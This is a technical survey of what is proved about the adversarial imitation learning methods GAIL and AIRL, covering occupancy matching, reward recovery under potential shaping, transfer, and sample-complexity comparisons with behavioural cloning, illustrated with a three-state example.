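# Robustness and transfer guarantees for adversarial imitation learning: what is proved for GAIL and AIRL

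## How GAIL and AIRL work, and what one may want guaranteed

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a hand-written reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small mistakes carry the learner into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then trains a learner on that reward. Many IRL methods are slow because they have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

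*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed a way to avoid the slow step. Its method, GAIL, trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the policy to make the two harder to distinguish. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which keeps this adversarial training but changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it at the end. The two training loops look almost the same, but the guarantees one can prove about their outputs differ considerably.

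### A three-state example

A three-state environment that Fu and colleagues use in one of their proofs is enough to show most of the important points. The agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The only action in A or B leads back to S. The reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S.

This is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a starting distribution, a reward r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state s′ given the current state s and action a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1−γ) = 10 steps, an agent that always chooses a earns a return of 4.74.

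The theory of both methods usually assumes a slightly different expert, one that also collects a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the action choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). With a bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy has a closed form:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a),  π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

V(s) is the value of being in a state, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking an action there. In state S the two Q-values differ by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the expert chooses a with probability 0.858 and b with probability 0.142. The expert gives up some reward to act more randomly, and its return, not counting the bonus, is 3.39.

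Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that entropy regularisation with any positive weight makes the optimal policy unique, whereas an unregularised problem can have many tied optima. It also makes the expert's mistakes informative, because how often the expert chooses b shows how much worse b is. Real experts may not behave this way, though. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, to an economist, it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, supports a more natural interpretation by proving that an agent with no taste for randomness, but with private random shocks from a particular distribution added to each option, produces exactly the same choice probabilities, though this too is an assumption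 about the expert.

The last piece of vocabulary is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For the expert in the example it is 0.452 for choosing a in S, 0.075 for choosing b in S, 0.406 for leaving A and 0.067 for leaving B. The return of any policy is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1−γ. The imitation gap, the expert's return minus the learner's, is therefore

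Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) r(s,a) / (1−γ).

A learner whose occupancies equal the expert's has a gap of zero under every reward, including the unknown true one. It also has the same policy as the expert in every state the expert visits, because dividing ρ(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s gives π(a|s).

### GAIL: from a classifier to matched occupancies

Ho and Ermon did not start from the classifier. They asked what policy comes out of running IRL, with a convex penalty ψ on the candidate cost functions (a cost is a negative reward), and then running reinforcement learning on the result. The answer is the policy that minimises

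−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E),

where H is the policy's discounted entropy and ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ: the largest amount, net of the penalty, by which any cost function can make the learner look worse than the expert. So IRL followed by reinforcement learning was already a way of matching occupancies, with the penalty fixing the yardstick. If ψ is constant, the match is exact. If ψ allows only linear combinations of a few hand-picked features, the learner need match only those features, and it can do so without resembling the expert. GAIL's penalty allows any negative cost function, and its conjugate turns out to be the score of the best possible classifier.

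In what follows D(s,a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labelling, which changes nothing of substance.) GAIL's objective is then

min over π, max over D:  E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

with E_E and E_π the averages over the expert's and the learner's occupancies and λ ≥ 0 the weight on entropy. To see what the inner maximum is, fix the policy and look at one state-action pair. Its contribution is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and so

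D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)).

Now put D* back. Write m for the average of the two occupancy measures, (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2. Then D* = ½ ρ_E/m and 1 − D* = ½ ρ_π/m. Each of the two factors of ½ contributes −log 2, and what remains is

−log 4 + KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ_π‖m).

KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) under p, which is zero only if p and q agree. The sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (some texts define it as half this sum). Against an ideal discriminator, a GAIL learner therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own occupancies and the expert's, minus the entropy term.

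Suppose the learner in the example starts by choosing a and b with equal probability in S. The divergence is then 0.154. The ideal discriminator gives 0.63 for choosing a and for leaving A, and 0.22 for choosing b and for leaving B. The learner's reward, −log(1 − D), is therefore 1.00 on the A branch and 0.25 on the B branch, so the next policy update favours a. If the learner overshoots and chooses a 95% of the time, the rewards become 0.64 on the A branch and 1.34 on the B branch, so the next update favours b. The two rewards are equal only when the learner chooses a with probability 0.858.

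The identity requires an ideal discriminator, meaning one that can represent any function (*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) calls this infinite capacity), has reached its optimum for the current policy, and has access to the true occupancies. Ho and Ermon's algorithm uses a neural network with two hidden layers as the discriminator and estimates the expert's occupancies from a finite set of trajectories. Each round, it takes one gradient step on the discriminator and then one step on the policy with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move at once. Although the derivation includes an entropy term, they set its weight λ to zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm.

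If ρ_π = ρ_E, then D* = ½ everywhere. The reward −log(1 − D) is then the same constant for every state and action, and a fresh learner trained on it with an entropy bonus would go back to choosing uniformly at random in S. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason why GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, and *f-IRL* (2020) makes the same point about several related methods. GAIL's useful output is therefore the policy, and the discriminator serves only to train it. When λ is above zero, the match is not quite exact. The learner ends up slightly more random than the expert, and D differs from ½ by just enough to keep it there.

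### AIRL: putting the policy inside the discriminator

The idea behind AIRL's discriminator comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. An ideal classifier between a data distribution p and a generator's distribution q outputs p/(p + q). Usually q is unknown and the network has to learn the whole ratio. But a policy can compute the probability of its own actions, so one can fill in q and leave only p to be learned. Finn and colleagues worked with whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried that version it learned poorly, scoring 461 on a simulated four-legged "ant" where their own method scored 1,239, so they moved to single steps:

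D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)).

Here f is the learned function and π(a|s) is the current policy's own probability, filled in. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Fit f by logistic regression, so that D separates expert steps from learner steps.
3. Set the learner's reward to log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning method.

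Substituting D into the reward from step 3 cancels the denominators and leaves f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the learner's own actions is the policy's entropy, so step 4 is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward. This is the same process that is assumed to have produced the expert's behaviour.

As an imitation method, AIRL minimises the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), whereas GAIL minimises Jensen–Shannon. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that with an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward log D − log(1 − D) equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), whose average under the learner is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). Behavioural cloning also minimises a KL divergence, but in the forward direction, and only between action choices in states that the expert visited. To find out which difference matters, the paper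 tested a variant of AIRL that minimises the forward KL divergence over states and actions together. With four subsampled demonstrations of the HalfCheetah running task, behavioural cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the variant 7,924. Each method had only three training runs, but behavioural cloning trails the other two by a very large margin, and the gap recurs across four tasks. Matching the expert's states seems to matter more than the direction of the divergence.

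Giving the discriminator the next state s′ as well does not change the target. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) proves that the Jensen–Shannon divergence over (s,a,s′) equals the one over (s,a). Expert and learner face the same dynamics, so the transition probability cancels from the ratio. (The argument fails if they do not.)

At the optimum AIRL's discriminator, like GAIL's, outputs ½ everywhere. But this time ½ is informative, because exp f/(exp f + π) = ½ forces exp f = π, and at the optimum π is the expert's policy. So

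f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

In the example, f is −0.15 for choosing a in S, −1.95 for choosing b, and 0 for leaving A or B. By the closed form above, log π_E is also Q − V, the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. The result depends on having reached the optimum. Before that, an ideal discriminator makes exp f equal to π_E(a|s) multiplied by the ratio of expert to learner visits to state s, so f also depends on how often the learner currently visits each state.

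### Potential shaping

That f is a perfectly good reward for the original environment. A learner trained on it chooses a with probability 0.858, as the expert does. Yet it looks nothing like the true reward: leaving A is worth +1 in truth and 0 under f. The reason both work is potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole trajectory the additions sum to

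Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + …
= −Φ(s₀),

because every term except the first cancels against its neighbour (for bounded Φ, the leftover term at the far end shrinks to zero). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays put. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this, and also a converse: apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe unless one knows something more about the environment.

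With Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(S) = 0, the shaped reward is +0.9 for choosing a, −0.9 for choosing b and 0 for leaving A or B. Shaping has moved the reward from being in the good state to choosing the action that leads there. AIRL's f is also a shaped reward, with V as the potential.

Suppose the doors are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent that knew the true reward would switch to b and earn 3.39 again. An agent trained on the shaped reward, stored as a table of states and actions, still receives +0.9 for choosing a, so it still chooses a 86% of the time and earns −3.39. The cancellation above does not depend on the dynamics, so the shaped reward would still be harmless if someone recomputed γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the new next states. The agent does badly because the shaping term was computed with the old next states and then stored as a function of state and action, which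 is what a discriminator over (s,a) does.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, and g, which depends only on the current state, is the reward to keep. In the example, one solution is g = r and h = V, where V is 5.54 in S, 5.99 in A and 3.99 in B. Choosing a then gives 0 + 0.9 × 5.99 − 5.54 = −0.15, as it should. AIRL's recovery theorem gives conditions on the dynamics and the reward under which g must equal the true reward up to a constant.

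### Four different guarantees

"AIRL works" could mean four things: the learner matches the expert in the training environment, g is the expert's reward, the learned reward or policy will work under new dynamics, or all of this holds despite bad data and wrong assumptions. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others, so each needs its own check, in this order. The function f equals log π_E only for a learner that has matched the expert. A reward is safe to reuse only if one knows how it may differ from the expert's. Tolerance to bad data is worth measuring only if the result holds on good data.

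The policy matches the expert in the training environment when their occupancies are close, which also keeps the imitation gap small. This can fail because there are too few demonstrations, or because training never reaches the point where the discriminator can do no better than output ½. Anyone who only wants to run the policy in that environment needs no further guarantee, including about any learned reward.

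Recovering the reward is harder than matching the expert, and a learner can match well even when it fails to recover the reward. Suppose the data contain ten visits to S. With probability 0.22, the expert chose b in none of them. A learner that copies those data always chooses a, and its return is 4.74, better than the expert's. But its log π(b|S) is minus infinity, so the inferred gap between A and B is infinite instead of 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accordingly measure the two errors separately, using a divergence between the trajectories of expert and learner for matching and a weighted distance between the true and estimated reward parameters for recovery.

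Transfer can mean running the old policy unchanged in a new environment (policy transfer) or training a new policy there on the learned reward (reward transfer). Fu and colleagues tried both on the ant, by disabling and shrinking two of its legs after training. GAIL's policy, near-optimal on the intact ant, scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3, against 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can help transfer but hurt imitation, as on the ordinary HalfCheetah task, where AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. Demonstrations from a single environment may also not be enough for transfer, however many there are. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) collect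 them under several different dynamics and choose which dynamics to ask the expert about next.

Tolerance is about what happens to the other three when their assumptions are false. If a fifth of the trajectories in the example come from someone who always chooses b, a is chosen 69% of the time in the data. GAIL will match that figure, giving a return of 1.77 when the real expert's return is 3.39, and the inferred gap between A and B shrinks from 2 to 0.87. The training curves would look normal, because the discriminator still ends at ½. Wrong assumptions about the expert do similar harm even when the data are clean. An expert with no entropy bonus would always choose a, whether A was much better than B or only marginally better. The demonstrations would be identical in both cases, so any difference in the inferred rewards would come from the model and not from the data.

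## How many demonstrations are needed to match the expert

GAIL's objective compares the learner's occupancies with the expert's, but in practice only N recorded expert trajectories are available. If states are continuous, as they are for a robot, no learner will exactly reproduce a recorded state. A discriminator that can represent any function can then memorise the recordings, output 1 on each of them and 0 everywhere else, and keep the Jensen–Shannon divergence at its maximum of log 4 whatever the learner does. The same would happen with fresh trajectories from the expert itself. Any guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations therefore has to restrict the discriminator.

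### How flexible the discriminator can be

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind. They simplify GAIL's loss by dropping the logarithms. For a fixed class 𝒟 of functions, the distance between two policies is then the largest difference that any function in the class can find between them:

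d(π, π′) = max over D in 𝒟 of ( E_π[D(s,a)] − E_π′[D(s,a)] ),

where the averages are long-run averages per step. The learner minimises this distance to the N recorded trajectories, each T steps long, and hopes that it will also be close to the expert who produced them. Suppose training gets within ε of the smallest possible distance to the recordings. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance to the real expert is within

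O( B √(log cov(𝒟) / (NT/ζ)) + B √(log(1/δ) / (NT/ζ)) ) + ε

of the smallest possible. B is the largest value any function in the class can take. The covering number cov(𝒟) is the number of functions one needs in order to have a close approximation to every member of the class, so it measures flexibility. NT/ζ is an effective sample size. Neighbouring steps of a trajectory resemble each other, so NT steps carry less information than NT independent observations, and ζ is the correction. It grows with the time that the expert's behaviour takes to forget its past.

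The bound depends on the number of steps, not the number of trajectories, so one long demonstration can replace many short ones. This requires the expert's behaviour to settle into the same steady pattern wherever it starts. A task that branches irreversibly early on doesn't meet this condition, because a single demonstration, however long, shows only one branch.

The paper's result for kernel rewards is easier to interpret than covering numbers for a general network. If every reward function in the class has the form θ·g(s,a), where g gives q fixed features and θ is a bounded weight vector, the error shrinks roughly as √(q/NT), ignoring logarithms. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about twice as much data to reach the same error. For the same class, Chen and colleagues also prove that alternating gradient steps on the policy and discriminator approach a stationary point, which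 they do not show for general networks.

A small class makes the distance easy to estimate, but the distance may then miss large differences in return. In the three-state example, suppose the functions in the class depend only on whether the agent is in S. Every policy spends the same share of time in S, so the distance between any two policies is zero. This distance therefore can't distinguish the expert, which has a return of 3.39, from an agent that always chooses b and has a return of −4.74.

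Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, put a number on this problem. They ask how much total weight one needs to build the true reward r out of functions in 𝒟, plus a constant. Call the answer ‖r‖. If the class contains r itself, ‖r‖ is at most 1. If it contains r only at a tenth of its size, and nothing else of use, ‖r‖ is 10. If no combination of its functions produces r, as with the functions that depend only on being in S, there is no guarantee at all. Otherwise, with high probability,

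imitation gap ≤ ‖r‖/(1−γ) × (policy-class error + estimation error + optimisation error).

A richer class lowers ‖r‖ but raises the estimation error, so an intermediate class is best. In experiments on three simulated locomotion tasks, Xu, Li and Yu controlled the discriminator's flexibility with a gradient penalty, which discourages its output from changing sharply between nearby inputs. Moderate penalties (0.1 or 1) worked better than none or a large one (10), consistent with the trade-off. Removing layers from the discriminator should also help according to the bound, but it made no significant difference.

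The bound is also far too loose to help decide how many demonstrations to collect. One part of the estimation error is 12√(log(2/δ)/k) for functions between −1 and 1, where k is the number of recorded state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, ‖r‖ = 1 and k = 1,000, this part alone allows a gap of 73 between the expert's discounted return and the learner's, when the largest possible gap is 200. Reducing it to 2 would take 1.3 million pairs. Yet adversarial methods often match an expert from a single trajectory of 1,000 steps.

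### The horizon comparison

The best-known argument that GAIL needs less data than behavioural cloning concerns the horizon, and Xu and colleagues (2020) give a clean version of it. Write TV for the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the formula for the imitation gap implies

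gap ≤ 2 r_max × TV(ρ_π, ρ_E) / (1−γ).

The occupancies can differ because the learner chooses different actions, or because those actions have carried it into different states. A single wrong action can put the agent in the wrong states for the rest of the horizon, and so

TV(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ e / (1−γ),

where e is the average total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action choices, in the states that the expert visits. Cloning makes e small and knows nothing about the learner's own states, so it needs both inequalities and ends up with a factor of 1/(1−γ)². GAIL works on the occupancies directly, so it needs only the first inequality and its factor is 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the factors are 10,000 and 100.

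In terms of the loss each method minimises, the bound for cloning is 2√2 r_max √ε/(1−γ)², where ε is the average KL divergence between the action choices. The bound for GAIL is 2 r_max √JS/(1−γ), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancies, defined here as the sum of its two KL terms.

The two factors multiply different errors, so the hundredfold difference between them doesn't mean that GAIL is a hundred times better at this horizon. Xu, Li and Yu give an example that illustrates this, which they use to show that the quadratic factor is unavoidable. An agent makes one choice, which sends it forever to a state worth +1 per step or to a state worth −1 per step. The expert picks the good state with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99 the true gap in value is 9.9. The cloning error e is 0.0005, because the starting state accounts for only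 1% of the discounted visits. The error in the occupancies is 0.05. Multiplying each error by 2 and by its own factor gives the same bound of 10 for this learner, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from how the error is measured.

The example confirms the quadratic factor when the error is measured by total variation. The version with √ε allows a gap of 295 here, which is more than the largest possible gap, so the example does not confirm that version.

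The comparison then depends on how small each method can make its own error from the same demonstrations. For a deterministic expert that the policy class can represent, Xu, Li and Yu's bound for cloning falls as 1/k, while their bound for GAIL falls as 1/√k. Ignoring constants and the complexity of the two classes, cloning has the better bound once k exceeds 1/(1−γ)², or 10,000 pairs at γ = 0.99. Their experiments are consistent with this. With three expert trajectories, cloning fell behind GAIL as the horizon grew, but it was competitive when demonstrations were plentiful.

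### The limits for small, discrete problems

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study what any imitation learning method could achieve. They consider episodes of T steps with M possible states and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the largest possible return is T. The expert may follow a different rule at every step, so seeing what it does in one state at step 5 doesn't help the learner predict what it will do in other states, or in the same state at step 6.

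Suppose first that the learner has only the demonstrations. At each step, the chance of meeting a state that the data do not cover at that step is about M/N. This can happen at any of the T steps, and each time the learner may lose all later reward, up to T. The expected gap is therefore of order MT²/N. Behavioural cloning achieves this rate, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor, even if the learner may run its own policy for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches.

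The number of demonstrations needed changes when the learner knows the dynamics. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the expert in states the data cover and elsewhere chooses actions to match the expert's distribution over states. Its gap to the expert is of order MT^1.5/N or T√(M/N), whichever is smaller. No method can do better than order MT/N.

Ignoring constants, if T = 1,000 and the allowed gap is 10% of the maximum return, these rates imply that cloning needs about 10,000 demonstrations per state. With known dynamics, 100 per state are enough, but fewer than 10 are not. GAIL does not know the dynamics, but it can learn about them by running its policy, so it can get at least some of this advantage.

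*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that matches occupancies in total variation at each step, with known dynamics and a deterministic expert. With M states, horizon T and N demonstrations, the method's worst-case gap to the expert is of order T√(M/N), which the paper proves is tight. The guarantee for behavioural cloning, MT²/N, is better only when N exceeds MT², which at T = 1,000 means a million demonstrations per state. The adversarial method therefore has the better guarantee at any realistic amount of data. However, its guarantee is uninformative until there are more demonstrations than states, so it cannot explain success with a single demonstration.

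### Why a single demonstration can be enough

That success is real, and it is dramatic. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to jump forward without falling over. Xu and colleagues (2022) gave cloning and their occupancy-matching method one expert trajectory each and varied the length of the episode. The average imitation gaps over five runs were:

| Episode length | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
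|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
| Occupancy matching | 16 | −6 | 33 | −32 |

On short episodes cloning is fine. On long ones it fails badly, and the gap for occupancy matching does not grow at all.

Their explanation is that in such tasks a mistake affects every later step. They model this with good and bad states. In every good state, the expert's action earns 1 and leads to each of the good states with positive probability. Any other action earns 0 and leads to a bad state, from which the learner cannot return to a good one. Under these assumptions, the gap of the matching method is at most of order 1 for any T and any number of states, and it falls as √(M/N) once N exceeds M. At every step but the last, the learner recovers the expert's action in every good state, including states that the demonstrations never visited.

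Their smallest example shows how this can happen. It has two good states, s1 and s2, one bad state, and two steps. The agent starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability. The data contain two demonstrations, and both happen to start in s1. At the second step, one is in s1 and the other is in s2.

Cloning has no data for s2 at the first step, so it picks an action at random there. It starts in s2 half the time and then picks the wrong action half the time, so it falls with probability 0.25. A fall loses both units of reward, so the gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

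The first step is equally uninformative for occupancy matching, because neither demonstration is in s2 and any action there creates the same mismatch. The second step does distinguish the actions. A wrong action in s2 moves some probability from the good states to the bad state, which the expert never visited, and this raises the mismatch there. Removing probability from a good state can lower the mismatch there only if the learner visits that state too often. The learner's and the expert's probabilities both sum to one, so the learner cannot visit every good state too often. Because the expert's action reaches every good state with positive probability, a wrong action also removes probability from at least one good state where this does not lower the mismatch. The total mismatch therefore rises. The best match is to take the expert's action in s2, which makes the gap zero.

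The advantage disappears if mistakes don't affect which states the agent visits later. In Xu and colleagues' worst case, the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does. Later steps therefore carry no information about earlier ones, each step is a separate imitation problem, and the gap grows linearly with T. Whether one demonstration is enough thus depends on the environment at least as much as on the algorithm. Hopper is only analogous to the favourable case, because its states are continuous and the robot survives small deviations.

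These comparisons also need care because the result can depend on whether cloning learns each step separately. In an artificial environment with 19 good states, one bad state and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cloning policy that did so had a gap of 998.87 from one demonstration, while occupancy matching had a gap of 0.71. At any step, a single demonstration covers one of the 19 good states, and in the other 18 the learner chooses at random. If the expert moves evenly among the good states, the learner makes a fatal mistake with probability 18/19 × ½ = 0.47 per step and earns about 1.1 before it reaches the bad state, which almost exactly matches the reported result. A cloning policy that used the same rule at every step would almost certainly have seen all 19 states in that one demonstration and copied the expert perfectly.

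### Cloning without the horizon penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this observation into a general theorem. They analyse behavioural cloning with the log loss, which adds up −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations and which many practitioners use already. The bound rests on three assumptions. The expert is deterministic, the class Π of candidate policies contains the expert, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

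gap ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. (They extend the result to infinite classes.) The number of steps does not appear.

The proof avoids the usual compounding of errors by considering whole trajectories. Let q be the probability that the learner would have chosen a different action somewhere along an expert trajectory. If the learner would have chosen the same action throughout, its trajectory and return match the expert's, so the gap in return is at most R × q. Following the learner instead of the expert gives the same q, because the two take the same actions until their first disagreement. The learner's later mistakes in unfamiliar states cannot worsen the bound, which already allows for losing the entire return. Minimising the log loss keeps q small because it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories.

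The gap can still depend on the horizon T through R and Π. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the gap grows linearly in T. If the policy also learns each step separately, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, which gives the quadratic rate of Rajaraman and colleagues. With 20 states and two actions, a policy that uses one rule throughout needs about 1,400 demonstrations to guarantee a gap of at most 10% of R (at δ = 0.05), while a policy with separate rules for 1,000 steps needs 1.1 million. Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, so the smaller figure is usually the relevant one.

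They also prove a lower bound that applies to adversarial methods. When the reward at each step can be as high as 1, there are problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method has an expected gap of at least a constant times T/N, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can consult the expert. Adversarial methods can need less data than log-loss cloning when the policy shares no parameters across steps or when the dynamics have a helpful structure, but none improves on it across all problems with a small, shared policy class.

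For stochastic experts the rate is slower. The gap is then at most of order

√(σ² log|Π| / N) + R log|Π| / N,

ignoring logarithms of N. Here σ² adds up, over the episode, how much the expert's own random choices vary in value. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than R². In the worst case the gap therefore falls only as 1/√N, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations one needs grows as T² again. Foster and colleagues prove that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable. This matters for AIRL, whose theory assumes a stochastic expert. The three-state example is much milder than the worst case. Without discounting, and with the same choice probabilities, a visit to S adds 4 × 0.858 × 0.142 = 0.49 to σ², and the agent is there every other step. So σ² is about 0.24T and the first term grows only as √T.

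This is consistent with the rate of MT² log(N)/N that Rajaraman and colleagues give for stochastic experts too, which is faster than 1/√N for large N, because they bound the average gap over all the datasets one might have drawn. In the three-state example, a learner that copies the observed frequency of a, p, has a return of 4.74 × (2p − 1). On average p equals the expert's probability of a, so the average gap is zero. But with 100 recorded visits to S, p is typically off by 0.035 and the return by 0.33, in either direction. Someone judging one particular policy has only one dataset, so they need the bound that holds with high probability.

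The results so far rest on quite different assumptions:

| Result | Expert | Policy class | Reward scale | Order of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues, cloning | deterministic | separate rule per step | 0 to 1 per step | MT²/N |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, known dynamics | deterministic | separate rule per step | 0 to 1 per step | smaller of MT^1.5/N and T√(M/N) |
| Xu and colleagues (2022), mistakes are irreversible, known dynamics | deterministic | separate rule per step | 0 to 1 per step | smaller of 1 and √(M/N) |
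| Foster and colleagues, log-loss cloning | deterministic, in the class | any finite class Π | 0 to R per episode | R log(size of Π)/N |
| Foster and colleagues, log-loss cloning | stochastic, in the class | any finite class Π | 0 to R per episode | at worst R√(log(size of Π)/N) |

Foster and colleagues tested log-loss cloning on the simulated two-legged walker Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider. They found that the gap between log-loss cloning and the expert, as a share of the achievable reward, did not increase with the horizon. This does not contradict the Hopper results, because with a single demonstration the bound from Foster and colleagues exceeds R and so allows a gap of any size.

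### When inverse reinforcement learning is maximum likelihood

If cloning can do so well, one may wonder what learning a reward adds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the most precise answer so far, for the entropy-regularised problem that underlies both GAIL and AIRL. Their "min-max" form of IRL looks for the reward r that minimises

J*(r) − (average total reward of the demonstrations under r),

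where J*(r) is the highest return any policy can reach under r, including an entropy bonus of weight β. An alternative is to choose the reward whose optimal policy π_r makes the demonstrations most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the principle behind log-loss cloning, but over a class of rewards.

The two turn out to be nearly the same. With an entropy weight of β and no discounting, the closed form for the optimal policy becomes β log π_r(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]. So at each step

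−β log π_r(a|s) = V(s) − V(s′) − r(s,a) + (V(s′) − E[V(s′)]).

The final bracket is luck: how much better the next state was than one could have expected. Adding this up over a trajectory cancels the intermediate values, as in potential shaping, and what remains is

−β Σ log π_r(a|s) = J*(r) − Σ r(s,a) + total luck,

where the total includes luck in the starting state. The left side is the maximum likelihood loss and the right side is the min-max loss plus luck. Luck averages to zero over infinitely many demonstrations, so in that limit the two methods agree. If the start and the dynamics are deterministic there is no luck at all, and they agree on every dataset. With random dynamics and finite data they can give different answers. The min-max loss remains convex in the reward, so one can minimise it efficiently, and the maximum likelihood loss in general does not.

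The equivalence also holds in the other direction. If we start from a class of policies and use β log π(a|s) as the reward for each one, V is zero everywhere, so luck vanishes whatever the dynamics. Log-loss cloning over a class of policies is therefore exactly min-max IRL over the logarithms of those policies, provided the logarithms are bounded. At its optimum, AIRL's f is a reward of this kind. Statistically, then, cloning and IRL differ in whether one assumes the policy or the reward is simple.

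Assume that the reward is θ·φ(s,a), with d known, bounded features φ and an unknown weight vector θ, and that no two values of θ lead to the same behaviour. Once the number of demonstrations N is above a certain threshold, the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions falls as 1/N, and so does the squared error in θ when each direction is weighted by the curvature of the loss. If the expert is optimal for some θ and the dynamics are deterministic, the KL divergence is of order d/N, with no dependence on the number of states. If no θ fits the expert, the KL result holds relative to the best available θ. Earlier analyses of IRL had a rate of 1/√N or assumed that the data cover all states.

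The weighting by curvature matters, as a two-step version of the three-state example shows. The agent chooses a or b in S, collects +θ in A or −θ in B, and stops. With θ = 1 and β = 1, the expert chooses a with probability 0.88 and the curvature is 0.42. A hundred demonstrations reduce the KL divergence to about 0.005 and determine θ to within about 0.15. With θ = 3, the expert chooses b only about once in 400 episodes, so a hundred demonstrations contain no b with probability 0.78. In that case, as with the ten recorded visits to S in the earlier example, the learner imitates well but its estimate of θ rises to the largest value allowed. The curvature falls to 0.01, and the threshold above which the theorem applies rises about 43-fold.

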